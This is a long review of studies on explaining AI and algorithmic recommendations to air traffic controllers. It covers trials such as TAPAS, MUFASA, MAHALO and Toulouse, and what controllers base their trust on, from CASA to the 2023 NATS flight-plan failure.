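The TAPAS flow prototype used a neural network to assign delays to flights, and tried to explain the network's choices with a decision tree, a second model that reaches an answer through a series of simple tests. The developers trained the tree to imitate the network. For a given flight and time step, the display showed which factors mattered for the chosen delay and which would have favoured a different one. For example, a branch might test whether the flight was in a hotspot and then how much delay it already had.

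People can read a decision tree much more easily than a neural network, but this tree only imitates the network that made the decision. Where it imitates the network badly, it may give a clear reason that had nothing to do with the delay. CODA avoids this problem in one version of its software, where a small tree makes the decision itself, so the displayed branch is the rule the software followed. That tree only decides whether the assistant should take on more or fewer routine tasks, which is much simpler than setting delays for thousands of flights.

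A saliency map shows how sensitive a network's output is to each of its inputs. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, tried one on a learned system that steered a single aircraft around a no-fly zone. They calculated

saliency = ∂Qmax / ∂s

where Qmax is the network's highest estimate of future reward and s is an input, such as heading or distance to the target. A bar chart showed the results at each step. Near the zone, the bars for its coordinates were the tallest, and on the final approach the distance to the target mattered most.

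The no-fly zone had one fixed position, so the network could not learn what would change if the zone moved. This makes the height of those bars hard to interpret, and the pattern may not mean that the software gave weight first to the danger and then to the destination. The chart also would not show a controller whether a turn was large enough. The researchers did not test the charts with controllers.

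Language models could put such reasons into fluent text. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) suggests some caution, although it tested nine models as controllers, not as explainers. The closest match to a human controller's wording scored 0.31 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. Giving the models a worked transcript made eight of the nine sound more like a controller but did not improve their scores from an automated judge. The paper concludes that the models often sound right without deciding correctly, and recommends keeping them out of the control loop. If their explanations have the same fault, controllers could find a bad recommendation more convincing because it is well phrased.

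### What Spanish operational staff used

The two TAPAS simulations give the fullest account of what staff did with these displays. Each lasted three days and used operational staff from ENAIRE, Spain's air traffic provider. The researchers watched over their shoulders, gave them questionnaires and debriefed them. The flow trial came first, and its lessons influenced the conflict trial several months later.

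| | Flow trial | Conflict trial |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Clear hotspots the day before | Resolve conflicts within the next 10 minutes |
| Participants | Staff familiar with day-ahead planning | Controllers familiar with the airspace |
| Traffic | Some of the busiest days of 2019, Madrid control centre | Three days in June and July 2019, two upper sectors at Madrid |
| Screens | Planning tool on one, explanations on the other | Second screen at first, then the radar screen |
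| Explanation | Decision tree and every step of the solution | Details of the conflict and ranked instructions, but nothing on how the network chose them |

In the flow trial, the staff found the explanations appropriate but sometimes hard to reach, and said the tool explained too much. During operations, they would not look up how the solution had developed at each step, though they thought this might help in training and certification. They wanted to see the effect on each sector, with figures such as the number of flights affected and the delay saved. Because the software's explanations were based on individual flights and traffic managers work by sector, an accurate explanation of one flight's delay did not give them the information they needed. They liked being able to start with the totals and trace a solution down to individual flights.

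A single proposal could bundle measures for hotspots in different sectors, and staff had to accept all of it or none, even if they agreed with the measures for one sector but objected to those for another. A better explanation would not have solved this problem. Staff did not reject the network-wide approach itself, as long as it was fair.

The controllers in the conflict trial wanted even less information: the aircraft involved, the time to the conflict, the separation at the closest point of approach, the best solution and when the aircraft should return to its planned route. A separate picture of the conflict added nothing to what they could already see on the radar. They preferred to see a single solution by default, with the option to look for others. Most said that more information would not necessarily have improved their understanding, because they had little time and could rely on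 their own experience.

Valle and colleagues conclude that users value seeing the impact of a solution more than having it explained. The evidence for this is fairly persuasive for traffic managers, who had a working explanation in front of them and still asked for something else. It is weaker for controllers, who judged whether they needed explanations of the network without having tried them. The two trials also differed in task, display and staff, so time pressure may not account for all the differences in their results.

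The paper does not report how many people took part, but three-day exercises are usually small. The findings rest on what participants said and observers noticed, without a log of how often anyone opened an explanation. The traffic was historical, and the controllers worked without the planning colleague who normally supports them. In the flow trial, the runs meant to represent current practice lacked CASA, the program that normally assigns delays, so staff had to work out regulations by hand. This would make any newer tool look more helpful.

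Official summaries of the project give explanation more weight than the trial paper does. One from the SESAR Joint Undertaking says the flow trial helped confirm that explainability is key to trust. The organisation's *TAPAS* page says controllers need a deeper understanding of solutions than people in roles that are not safety-critical. The trial paper, however, reports that accuracy and reliability mattered more than explanation in live conflicts. The accounts may partly agree if "understanding" means understanding the traffic, which controllers certainly need. The trial paper is the better guide to whether controllers want the algorithm explained, because it describes what the participants did and said.

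### A heat map against a plain solution

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) report a more controlled comparison in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*. Eleven experts, mostly instructors, and ten students near the end of their training assessed conflict solutions in a simulator in Toulouse. The solutions came from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, not from a learned system.

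The plain display showed the new path, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The researchers called it a "black box", although it already showed the predicted effect. The other display added a heat map of paths that the algorithm had explored, with green for paths that kept the aircraft more than 7 miles apart and red for those that brought them closer. The map let a controller see whether an aircraft could turn the other way, or how long it could wait before turning.

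The heat map lowered an index of mental workload based on brain activity and made participants more willing to use the tool. Both effects were statistically significant but small. The type of display accounted for about 1.6% of the variation in the workload index and 7% of the variation in willingness. Whether participants were experts or students accounted for 25% of the variation in willingness, and students were more willing. The heat map did not significantly change how much participants thought the tool would improve their work.

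In interviews, however, experts ultimately preferred the plain display and worried that the heat map would clutter the screen and hide important information. Students were open to both. The statistical test showed no difference in how the two groups responded to the heat map, but with 21 people and one scored scenario per display, it could easily have missed one. The researchers call the results exploratory. The lower workload could mean that people understood the solution more easily or that they examined it less. The experiment did not measure whether they became better at spotting a bad solution.

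### Learning the tool and using it live

Participants in several of these studies saw more use for explanations in training than in live work. In the TAPAS trials, staff appreciated explanations while learning how the software approached a problem, but rarely looked at them once they understood it. The participants in Toulouse also thought the heat map was better suited to training and planning, although the researchers warn that trainees who rely on it too early may adopt the software's way of solving problems before developing their own.

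Detailed records could also help instructors work out, after an exercise, why an agent acted when it did. Mallard, the rule-based agent that Kent and colleagues propose, links each instruction to the condition that triggered it and the manoeuvre it belongs to.

What controllers learn in training will help them most when the software behaves as it did then. Unexpected recommendations are harder to handle. In their guidelines, Cocchioni and colleagues advise more transparency when the person and the software disagree, but they also say that transparency suits tasks without tight time limits. A controller who disagrees with the software about a live conflict has little time, so the two pieces of advice are hard to reconcile. One controller in the CODA workshops objected, "You don't want to lose time by checking".

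Cocchioni and colleagues suggest that in time-critical situations, showing the separation a recommendation aims for would be enough. Controllers could then spot a turn that leaves only 4.9 miles between aircraft, but they couldn't tell from that figure whether a turn meets the fail-safe standard that NATS teaches.

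## Does showing the reasoning make controllers accept the advice?

Developers who add an explanation to a recommendation usually hope controllers will accept it more often. If controllers reject good advice because they can't see the basis for it, showing it should help. Research outside aviation gives this some support. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, cite studies of online shopping and similar services in which people trusted and accepted suggestions more when they came with explanations. But they also cite a finding that a well-designed explanation can hide a system's errors.

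The rival idea is that conformance matters more than seeing the reasoning, meaning that controllers accept a recommendation when it matches what they would have done anyway. For example, a controller who was about to turn the northbound aircraft 15 degrees left does not need the system to explain why it recommends that turn.

If explanation drives acceptance, controllers should accept more advice when the display shows more of the reasoning, and the gain should be largest when the advice differs from their own method. If similarity matters more, controllers should favour advice that resembles their own solutions, and the display should make little difference.

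### Controllers who unknowingly advised themselves

*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment by MUFASA, a European research project, that largely isolated the effect of similarity by taking its advice from controllers rather than an algorithm. Sixteen controllers at Shannon in Ireland, three of them trainees, first solved conflicts by hand in two-minute exercises. In the fourth week of the trial, they worked with what the researchers presented as an automated aid. Half of its recommendations replayed the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict. The other half were a colleague's solution, which also worked but moved a different aircraft or moved the same aircraft in a different way.

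The researchers rotated the traffic picture and renamed its points, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own work.

The controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded to their own solutions faster, in 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9, and gave them higher agreement ratings. All three differences were statistically significant. The display was the same in both conditions, so the most likely cause is the advice's similarity to the controller's own solution.

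Busy traffic had almost as large an effect. Controllers accepted 74.6% of recommendations in the busy exercises and 57.0% in the quiet ones. Westin suspects that they did not fully evaluate the advice under time pressure. The busy and quiet exercises also contained different conflicts, which may account for part of the gap. But if Westin is right, a tool's acceptance rate can rise because controllers are checking its advice less.

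The controllers had little reason to check the advice for danger, because the researchers had told them it would always solve the conflict, though not always in the best way. The researchers also encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. They had 15 seconds to answer, and the simulator ran at four times normal speed. We can therefore learn a good deal from MUFASA about what controllers like, but very little about how well they judge safety.

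Oddly, controllers rejected about a quarter of their own solutions (64 of 256 according to Westin, 61 according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* page). If only similarity mattered, they should have accepted nearly all of them.

### Why people turn down their own solutions

Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested whether showing the reasoning makes controllers accept the advice in their 2015 experiments. Fourteen Swedish participants, five experienced controllers and nine trainees, solved the same right-angle conflict four times, with other exercises in between to disguise the repetition. Seven always sent the aircraft they moved behind the other one, four always sent it in front, and three did both. They were much less consistent about which aircraft to move and which way to turn it, and only three always turned the same aircraft to the right.

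In the crossing example, a controller who prefers to send one aircraft behind the other can turn the northbound aircraft left, behind the eastbound one, or turn the eastbound aircraft right, behind the northbound one. The controller may think of these as the same solution, but they look different on the radar screen because a different aircraft turns, and in a different direction. A replay of one could easily seem wrong on a day when the controller had the other in mind. Researchers who want to give controllers "their own" solution must first decide which of its features the controller cares about.

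The nine trainees then took part in a test of two versions of the solution space diagram. The simpler version showed only the headings open to an aircraft at its current speed, so a trainee had to scroll through the speeds to see the rest. The richer version showed every speed at once, and the shape of each conflict area indicated where the other aircraft was.

The trainees found the richer display more cluttered but said it made the reasons for a solution much easier to understand. They accepted recommendations at the same rate with either display, 26 of 36 overall. They accepted 14 of the 18 recommendations that matched their own style and 12 of the 18 that did not, but this difference was not significant.

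This result is useful because the trainees reported better understanding but did not accept more of the advice. But nine people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the researchers concede that the richer display gave a better picture of the traffic without showing why the software had chosen one solution over another.

The five experienced controllers took a different test and accepted 19 of 20 recommendations. Acceptance was already so high that changing the advice or the display could not have raised it much. Some said they had accepted advice they did not agree with, so the acceptance rate is a poor measure of what the controllers thought.

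*Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* (2019) comes closer to testing an explanation of the reasoning. It split 16 participants into two groups. One group's display stated the variables behind the automation's reasoning, while the other group had to infer them from the picture. Acceptance, workload and frustration did not differ significantly between the groups. Both groups could also preview the software's solution beside their own, but neither made full use of this. The group with the explicit display received more short-term collision alerts. This may be chance with so few participants, but if a larger trial found the same thing, it would matter far more than any change in acceptance.

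### Three kinds of advice on three displays

Westin and colleagues tested similarity and explanation together in the MAHALO experiment, which involved 34 controllers. They analysed data from 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The Italian group averaged 21 years in the job and the Swedish group 16.5.

Each controller received "personal" advice based on their own past solutions, "group" advice learned from many controllers, and "optimal" advice from the tuned avoidance rule. Each kind appeared on all three of the project's displays: the heading line alone, the line with the diagram, and both with text. Controllers saw all nine combinations in two conflicts, for 18 runs each. The two aircraft converged at 68 degrees in Scenario A and at 134 degrees, closer to head-on, in Scenario B.

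The controllers supervised a software agent that did the routine work, such as handing over flights and issuing climbs. When the agent proposed a turn for one of the two aircraft in conflict, the controller could accept it, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its level instead. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advice outright and move the other aircraft. Controllers in Italy could not refuse the advice, so low acceptance there means that they altered it.

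The researchers took seven measures:

- what the controller did with the advice
- agreement with it, from 0 to 100
- how far it resembled the controller's own solution
- how well the controller understood why the system suggested it
- workload
- response time
- the difference between the separation the advice aimed for and the separation the controller's final solution achieved

The kind of advice made a difference, but no kind did best everywhere.

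| Trial and conflict | Which advice controllers agreed with more | How far they moved from the advised distance, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, Scenario A | Optimal, over personal and group | 0.54 miles for optimal, 1.62 for personal, 1.52 for group |
| Italy, Scenario B | No overall favourite | No significant difference |
| Sweden, Scenario A | Personal and optimal, over group | 0.70 miles for personal, 1.45 for group, 2.02 for optimal |
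| Sweden, Scenario B | Personal and group, over optimal | Significantly farther for optimal than for the other two |

In the Italian results for Scenario A, controllers preferred the advice that ignored their preferences, but they also rated it as more like their own solution than the "personal" advice. The personal recommendations had apparently failed to capture how they worked, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the similarity idea.

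In the Swedish trial, too, in all three cases where agreement differed between kinds of advice, controllers agreed more with the advice they rated as more like their own. So perceived similarity predicted agreement better than the researchers' labels did. This is only suggestive, because controllers gave both ratings in the same pause, and someone who likes a solution may well decide they would have thought of it.

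The displays had much less effect. Westin and colleagues found no significant main effect of transparency, and controllers tended to respond slightly less favourably when the display showed more. The evidence on acceptance is less direct than on some other measures, because the statistical test compared all nine combinations of display and advice at once and so could not separate their effects. The researchers used the same kind of test for understanding and perceived similarity. They tested the effect of the display separately for agreement, workload, response time and distance.

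The display and the type of advice interacted in one case, the Italian Scenario B. As the display showed more, agreement with group advice rose, while agreement with personal and optimal advice fell (p = .011). The researchers had expected explanation to help most when the software's solution differed from the controller's. Agreement with optimal advice should therefore have risen, because that advice was not based on controllers' preferences.

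### What the target distance gives away

Westin and colleagues think the richer displays made it easier for controllers to see the software's target separation. A controller who usually leaves 7 miles between aircraft may accept a heading line without thinking about the exact distance. If the text gives the target as 10.5 miles, the same controller can see that the gap is wider than necessary and will probably reduce it.

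For each conflict, the researchers split the controllers in half by how close their usual distance was to the target of the optimal advice. With the fullest display in the Italian Scenario B, the median change in distance was zero for the closer half and 2.57 miles for the farther half. In the Swedish Scenario B, the medians were 1.05 and 3.24 miles. As the display showed more, the closer half generally responded the same or better, while the farther half tended to respond worse.

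In the Swedish case, both halves were reducing a separation of 10.5 miles, so a cut of 3.24 miles still left the aircraft safely apart, with more than 7 miles between them. Those controllers had understood the advice well enough to see what they disliked about it.

This explanation fits the way controllers work and is probably right, at least partly, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the figures. The researchers decided to split the controllers into two groups after noticing that their usual distances formed two clusters, and each group had only nine people in Italy and seven in Sweden. In the Italian Scenario B, the dividing line fell between preferences 1.0 mile and 1.1 miles from the target, so some controllers in opposite groups had nearly identical preferences.

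There were also 84 comparisons between the two halves, covering seven measures, three displays and four combinations of country and conflict. Eleven were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about four. Nearly all of the eleven favoured the closer half, and six came from the fullest display, as expected if the explanation is right. But in the Italian Scenario A, when the display showed only the line, the farther half agreed more with the advice.

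The interaction in the Italian Scenario B deserves similar caution. It was one significant result among 16 tests, which covered four numerical measures in each of four combinations of country and conflict. If there were no real interactions and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result that strong would still be about one in six.

The advice itself caused further problems. The personal advice was based on only a handful of solutions, which were often inconsistent, and all the advice moved just one aircraft. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project summary on the EU's research results site, points out that this did not suit controllers who solve a conflict by turning both aircraft slightly. Four of the 14 participants in the 2015 experiments worked that way, so even the personal advice did not match their method.

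In Sweden, the optimal advice also had a wider target separation than in Italy and arrived more than a minute later. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend giving advice before the controller has decided what to do, but many of the Swedish controllers had probably already decided when it arrived. They may have responded less favorably to optimal advice in Scenario B because of the wider separation, the delay or both.

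Controllers may also have needed little explanation. In Sweden, they mostly rated their understanding of personal advice at 5 or 6 out of 6 when they saw only the line. They understood group advice less well in Scenario A, where the middle half of the ratings ran from 3 to 6. This was the one case with clear room for improvement, but adding the diagram and then the text did not improve understanding. With both, the middle half of the ratings ran from 3 to 5.3. Repetition may have played a part, since each controller met the same conflict nine times and could learn a lot about it without reading anything.

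The lack of an effect could mean that controllers don't respond to explanations, or that these particular explanations contained little they didn't already know. The trainees' experiment favours the first reading, because understanding improved there and acceptance did not, but MAHALO's results cannot show which is correct.

The paper also provides little evidence about trust. The project's research question, as stated on CORDIS, included controllers' trust, but none of the paper's seven measures addressed it directly.

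Most importantly for safety, MAHALO gave controllers no bad advice to catch. The optimal advice always aimed for more than the 5-mile minimum separation, and Westin and colleagues report no unsafe recommendations. Controllers changed the advice to suit a preference or to make the solution more efficient. The experiment shows how explanation affects those changes, but not whether it would help a controller notice a turn that left only 4 miles between aircraft.

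### The storyboard in Toulouse

The Toulouse trial, with 11 experts and 10 students, compared the plain solution and the heat map with a third display, which Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024) call the storyboard in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*. The storyboard showed the genetic algorithm's solution as a series of steps in time, a less efficient alternative, and what the controller would have to do if they waited too long.

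Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and then had up to a minute with one of the displays. They drew the solution they would use and answered questions about the advice.

The storyboard gave the most complete explanation of the three, but participants understood it least, and the group as a whole understood it significantly less well than the plain solution. Experts rated their understanding of how the software had arrived at its solution at 4.0 out of 5 for the plain display, 3.5 for the heat map and 3.2 for the storyboard. Students rated theirs at 4.4, 4.1 and 3.7. A table in the same paper shows almost equal scores for a very similar question, so the exact figures are not reliable. The richer displays did not do better than the plain one in either set of figures.

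Unlike MAHALO, this trial included a question about trust, which was whether participants had felt confident when using the tool. The average scores were 2.89 for the plain solution, 3.11 for the storyboard and 3.22 for the heat map, but these differences were not significant. Students trusted the advice significantly more than experts did, whichever display they saw. One question is a weak measure of trust, but the result is consistent with the other evidence that the display has a small effect.

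Participants found the plain solution significantly more acceptable as a tool than either alternative, mainly because the experts did. Students had no clear preference. Cartocci and colleagues, however, found people slightly more willing to use the tool when it had the heat map. The two papers cover the same 21 people, so their differing results are a good reason not to rely much on either.

The researchers also measured brain activity, using an index meant to capture an immediate, instinctive reaction for or against something. On that index, experts tended to favour the storyboard over the plain solution, although all 11 said in interviews that they preferred the plain one. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the experts' instincts differed from their considered opinions. But the tendency was not statistically significant, and what experts say about using a tool at work seems the better guide.

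The interviews are more informative than the scores. Experts tended to compare the software's solution with their own and assume their own was better. Students gave the two more equal weight. The people who began to doubt themselves when the solutions differed were mostly students. One controller was reluctant to accept any solution but their own because they feared they couldn't recover quickly if something went wrong.

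Experts also noticed that the algorithm tended to move few aircraft, while they would sometimes move several so that no single flight was disrupted too much. The heat map could not have resolved this disagreement, because it showed which paths were safe, and the experts were objecting to what the algorithm counted as a good solution. Telling them that the algorithm penalised extra instructions might have been more useful, though it might well have made them more confident in rejecting its advice.

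Most participants saw no use for the software in conflicts between two aircraft, but thought the plain solution could help with three or more. This also limits what MUFASA and MAHALO can show, because their advice dealt only with two-aircraft conflicts. Experienced controllers can solve most of those unaided, so they have little to gain from the advice or an explanation of it. The results might differ for conflicts that are hard to work out alone. But participants thought the heat map and storyboard were least suitable for complex situations, because these displays took longer to read.

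### Meeting the controller halfway

Newer experiments no longer limit the choice to the controller's own method or the most efficient one. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) describes work by Guleria and colleagues on a learned system that offered controllers three kinds of advice. One matched the controller's usual behaviour as closely as possible, one minimised travel time, and one was a compromise. To find the compromise, the software generated several solutions between the two extremes, scored each for similarity and efficiency, and chose the one with the highest weighted total.

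In the crossing example, suppose a controller usually turns the northbound aircraft 20 degrees, which leaves 9.8 miles of separation, and the most efficient safe turn is 11 degrees, which leaves 5.4 miles. A compromise might be a 15-degree turn, which leaves 7.4 miles. The controller would recognise the manoeuvre, and the aircraft would fly a shorter path than usual.

Controllers most liked the advice that matched their own behaviour, and they liked the compromise almost as much. They were less willing to accept the purely efficient advice. This suggests that designers can let the advice differ somewhat from a controller's habits before the controller objects.

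Learning those habits takes a lot of data. Guleria and colleagues recorded more than 570 conflicts from two controllers to train a separate model for each, and the models could predict only heading changes. MAHALO had only 36 conflicts per controller.

One of those two controllers was very consistent and accepted the other's solution only when it looked identical to their own. The other had less radar experience and sometimes adopted the first controller's solution because it seemed more efficient. The survey suggests that similarity may matter mainly to experienced controllers. The experts in Toulouse fit that idea, but the Swedish participants in 2015 do not. Among them, the experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 recommendations and the trainees were choosier. Those two groups did different tests, and all these samples are small, so the question is open.

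The survey slightly overstates the evidence when it concludes that personalisation plays an important role in raising acceptance. MUFASA and the work by Guleria and colleagues clearly support that conclusion, but the trainees' result was not significant and MAHALO's varied from one conflict to the next. Similarity probably helps when the software correctly identifies what the controller cares about, which so far it has often failed to do.

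### When a lower acceptance rate is good news

Showing controllers more of the reasoning did not lead them to accept significantly more of the advice overall in the trainees' experiment, the 2019 experiment or MAHALO, even though the three used different software, displays and participants. The trials were small enough to miss a modest benefit, but a large one would probably have shown up in at least one of them.

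The explanations may still have worked. In a hypothetical example from CORDIS, a tool gives poor advice. Showing controllers how it works should make them agree with it less, because they would see what was wrong. Westin and colleagues take the same view and call the general aim of raising acceptance misleading. They would rather judge transparency by whether it helps controllers decide if a solution suits the situation.

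Suppose a tool recommends 20 turns, four of which would leave less than 5 miles between aircraft. A controller who sees only a heading line accepts all 20. When the screen also shows the predicted distance, the controller rejects three of the four unsafe turns, along with one sound turn for being too wide. Acceptance falls from 100% to 80%, and the number of unsafe instructions falls from four to one. Researchers who measured only acceptance would conclude that the display had failed.

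A falling acceptance rate doesn't prove that controllers are judging the advice well. In MAHALO, the optimal advice was already safe, and changing it took controllers some time. Some changes may have shortened a flight, as when Swedish controllers reduced a separation of more than 10 miles, but others may have lengthened one.

The same caution applies to advice that resembles a controller's own solutions, which is in some ways a more dangerous means of raising acceptance. Controllers in MUFASA accepted advice more readily and more quickly when it repeated their own solutions, although it was no safer. Westin warns that software designed to match a person's style can influence their trust regardless of how well it performs.

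Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggested in 2015 that a new tool could begin with familiar advice and move gradually towards better solutions as controllers came to trust it. The 2025 survey also finds this promising. It would address the problem that controllers may not use a tool until they trust it and can't learn to trust it until they use it. But controllers would get into the habit of accepting advice when they could check it at a glance, and would then carry that habit over to advice that was harder to judge.

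Cocchioni and colleagues, drawing on MAHALO and the Toulouse trial, conclude that the greatest benefits came from advice that closely matched the controller's style and included little explanation. They add that transparency is not necessarily required as long as the system is effective. That may be true of a tool's average performance, but a controller looking at a single recommended turn doesn't know whether that turn is a good one. The 2025 survey warns that tools built to win high acceptance could become persuasive enough to lead controllers into dangerous decisions, and notes that few researchers have considered this problem in air traffic control.

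## What else do controllers base their trust on?

Controllers had to decide how far to trust their software long before anyone tried to explain a recommendation to them. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, studied how they do this by watching controllers at work in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulator sessions. They also recorded discussions, averaging an hour, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a national training college. This method, called ethnography, aims to reveal what people do so routinely that they wouldn't think to mention it.

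The study is part of Project Bluebird, which aims to bring agents like Hawk and Falcon into air traffic control. The tools the controllers discussed warn of possible conflicts but don't propose turns, so the findings apply to route recommendations only indirectly.

### Knowing where a tool goes wrong

One controller said that when they wanted to climb an aircraft, at least half of the potential conflicts a tool showed were never conflicts. Controllers had to get good at picking out the real ones. Another said that 90% of what a tool did was "spot on", and that they were careful in the situations where it had caught them out before.

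Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge a tool's "trust contours". A controller may trust the same tool fully in one situation and hardly at all in another, and keeps adjusting the boundary between such situations with experience. On this view, an imperfect tool can still be useful as long as its users can recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

Suppose two tools each give 100 warnings, of which 10 are false. The first tool's false warnings all involve climbing aircraft, which account for 20 of its warnings. A controller who knows this can check those 20 and mostly trust the rest. The second tool's false warnings follow no pattern the controller can see, so the controller must check all 100 or accept the errors. The tools are equally accurate, but the first is much easier to work with. A learned system could easily be like the second tool, because nobody wrote a rule from which users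 could work out where to expect mistakes.

According to Procter and Rouncefield (2026) in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, controllers find these boundaries by remembering awkward cases from their own experience or from colleagues, comparing one tool with another, and drawing on what they know of how the tool works. They are also trained never to base a decision on a tool alone.

Knowing how a tool works is a different form of transparency from the explanations of individual recommendations that MAHALO and the Toulouse trial tested. For example, the conflict detection tool bases its predictions on the clearances that controllers have issued. A controller who knows this can guess that a prediction will be unreliable if the system doesn't yet have the latest clearance. The controller only has to learn this once, and doesn't have to read anything extra during a conflict. The weak results of those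 two studies therefore don't count against this kind of understanding.

Interviews reveal more about how controllers think about their tools than about how well they judge them. The 90% figure is one person's impression, which nobody checked against a log of warnings. Controllers remember the times a tool misled them, but they can't report misplaced trust that never caused trouble. Watching them work helps a little, though an observer can't see mental checks. An operations room's good safety record doesn't prove that each controller judges the tools correctly, since colleagues, procedures and alarms also catch mistakes.

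### Colleagues and qualifications

Besides their tools, controllers trust one another and the institution that trains them and holds them to account. Procter and Rouncefield (2026) call these kinds of trust a "trust architecture" and argue that safe and efficient control depends on all of them together.

For example, controllers consider it bad controlling to hand over an aircraft to the next sector off the agreed heading or level. With an experienced colleague whose style they know well, they may leave part of the agreement unspoken and use shortcuts that save time and fuel. With someone less familiar or newly qualified, they are more formal and state their intentions explicitly. They still accept that the newcomer can do the job, because the institution has trained and "validated" that person for that sector.

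UK controllers work in watches, groups that share the same shifts, so they have time to learn each other's habits. They monitor how busy their colleagues are and adapt. They also swap tips about the tools, and one controller said that different watches use the same equipment differently. Diane Vaughan had earlier found distinct watch cultures in the United States. Procter and Rouncefield treat this sharing as a strength, and it probably is, but a mistaken belief about a tool could spread through a watch in the same way.

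A controller could treat recommendation software like a newly qualified colleague and check its work closely at first. But unlike a human colleague, the software won't adapt when the controller is busy unless its developers have designed it to. Procter and Rouncefield therefore want the display to help controllers judge the software as they work, so that controllers don't have to do all the adapting.

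### Watching Hawk and Falcon

Procter and colleagues then asked controllers to judge Hawk and Falcon by watching them run a simulated sector and saying aloud what they thought. After talking to controllers, the researchers had chosen to display the relevant aircraft and, for Falcon, its planned paths.

Marking the relevant aircraft helped controllers work out why an agent had made a mistake. In the exercise with the 12-knot catch-up, the display showed that Hawk had counted the slower aircraft as a risk, so the controllers could see why it was being too cautious. When Hawk left another aircraft on its assigned heading, they recognised this as poor controlling but said they didn't understand the reason for it. They spotted both faults by comparing Hawk's work with what a competent controller would do, but the display helped explain only the first.

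The controllers liked having Falcon's complete plan for each aircraft but found Hawk's behaviour easier to interpret. One pointed out that Falcon also showed its plans for all the other flights.

Seeing what an agent was doing did not always make controllers trust it. One controller described becoming "a lot more negative" when an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, and more so when it did this again. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may not trust even a safe and transparent agent if its work falls below their professional standards.

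This is partly encouraging, because the controllers were judging the agents on their work. But an agent can have poor technique without giving unsafe advice. A controller frustrated by an agent's late planning may also dismiss it when it detects a conflict that the controller has missed.

The study is preliminary, and its conclusion that transparency is an essential foundation for trust goes further than its design allows, because it had no comparison sessions without the displays. The paper doesn't report how many controllers took part, and the research team included people who had helped develop and test the agents. The controllers also had no traffic of their own to manage, so they had time to comment on every decision and probably noticed more than they would when working a busy sector.

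### Why traffic managers trust CASA

The Spanish staff in the TAPAS flow trial trusted CASA, Europe's slot allocation program, without seeing inside it, which suggests that trust doesn't have to start with transparency. Valle and colleagues report that the staff were also willing to let new flow software select and carry out solutions under their supervision, without much explanation. They expected to come to trust the new software by using it, provided it was effective.

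CASA is only partly a black box, however, because its rules are public, even if staff may not follow each calculation. Pierre explains in the operations manual how CASA orders flights, how many slots it keeps back for flights that change their plans late, and what happens when a flight crosses several regulated areas. Operators at the Network Manager can see each flight's priority factor in the slot list and give a flight a different slot by hand.

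People also make the main decision before CASA starts. *A Sequential Planning Framework* (2025) describes how local traffic managers propose a regulation, and the Network Manager agrees to it and activates it with a set place, period and hourly rate. CASA then distributes the delay. Choosing a good regulation depends heavily on veteran managers' experience, and they often revise their choices. EUROCONTROL noted that rapid updates to regulations were twice as frequent in 2023 as in 2022. Managers therefore trust CASA with a limited job, and they can change the regulation if the result is poor.

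Even so, "it works" describes only the results that managers look at. Ruiz, Kadour and Choroba (2019), researchers at EUROCONTROL, examined what happens when regulations interact. Suppose the Warsaw flight crosses two regulated sectors, one requiring a 10-minute delay and the other 25. CASA gives the flight the longer delay and forces it into the first sector's list 15 minutes later than that sector required. The flight loses its normal place in the order there, which can affect other flights and, through them, other sectors. A manager watching one sector would see the overload disappear and might never learn that another allocation would have caused less delay.

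### When a good record is enough

A good record can replace an explanation if the system has done the same job many times in similar conditions and somebody would have noticed its mistakes. CASA nearly meets this test for ordinary overloads. A system that advises on conflicts would take much longer to meet it, because the most dangerous errors should be rare.

After n uses of a system without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, as long as the uses are independent and future ones are similar. This is because a system that fails with probability p each time has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n uses without a failure, and setting that chance equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n.

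Suppose a controller receives 20 recommendations a shift and sees no unsafe ones in 150 shifts. Those 3,000 recommendations are only enough to rule out a failure rate above about one in 1,000. A centre that pooled the records of 200 such controllers could rule out a rate above about one in 200,000. A single controller sees too few recommendations to judge how often rare errors occur, and so has to rely on the institution to collect the evidence and report it honestly.

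Even a very long record without failures can be misleading. A UK system that converts flight plans into a format air traffic control can use went into service in September 2018 and processed more than 15 million plans without causing a delay. It is conventional software and doesn't make recommendations. By the same calculation, its record ruled out a failure rate above about one in 5 million plans. At an average of about 8,300 plans a day, that could still mean a failure about every 20 months.

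On 28 August 2023, the system received a plan with a unique combination of six attributes, involving two waypoints with identical names. According to NATS's final report, the software couldn't process the plan and shut down to avoid sending controllers inaccurate data. Staff had to enter flight plans by hand for six hours, and only about 75% of planned flights operated. NATS had specified logic that would have handled the case, but the manufacturer had inadvertently left it out of the code. Comparing the code with the specification line by line might have revealed the omission, which had gone unnoticed through years of ordinary traffic.

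A track record also loses value when the software changes. In April 2018, the EUROCONTROL system that runs CASA failed for several hours. It had failed only once before, in 2001, according to London South East, a financial news site. Carey reports in *Software Mix-Up Caused Network Outage, Eurocontrol Says* that a mistaken link between a test of new software and the live system triggered the 2018 failure.

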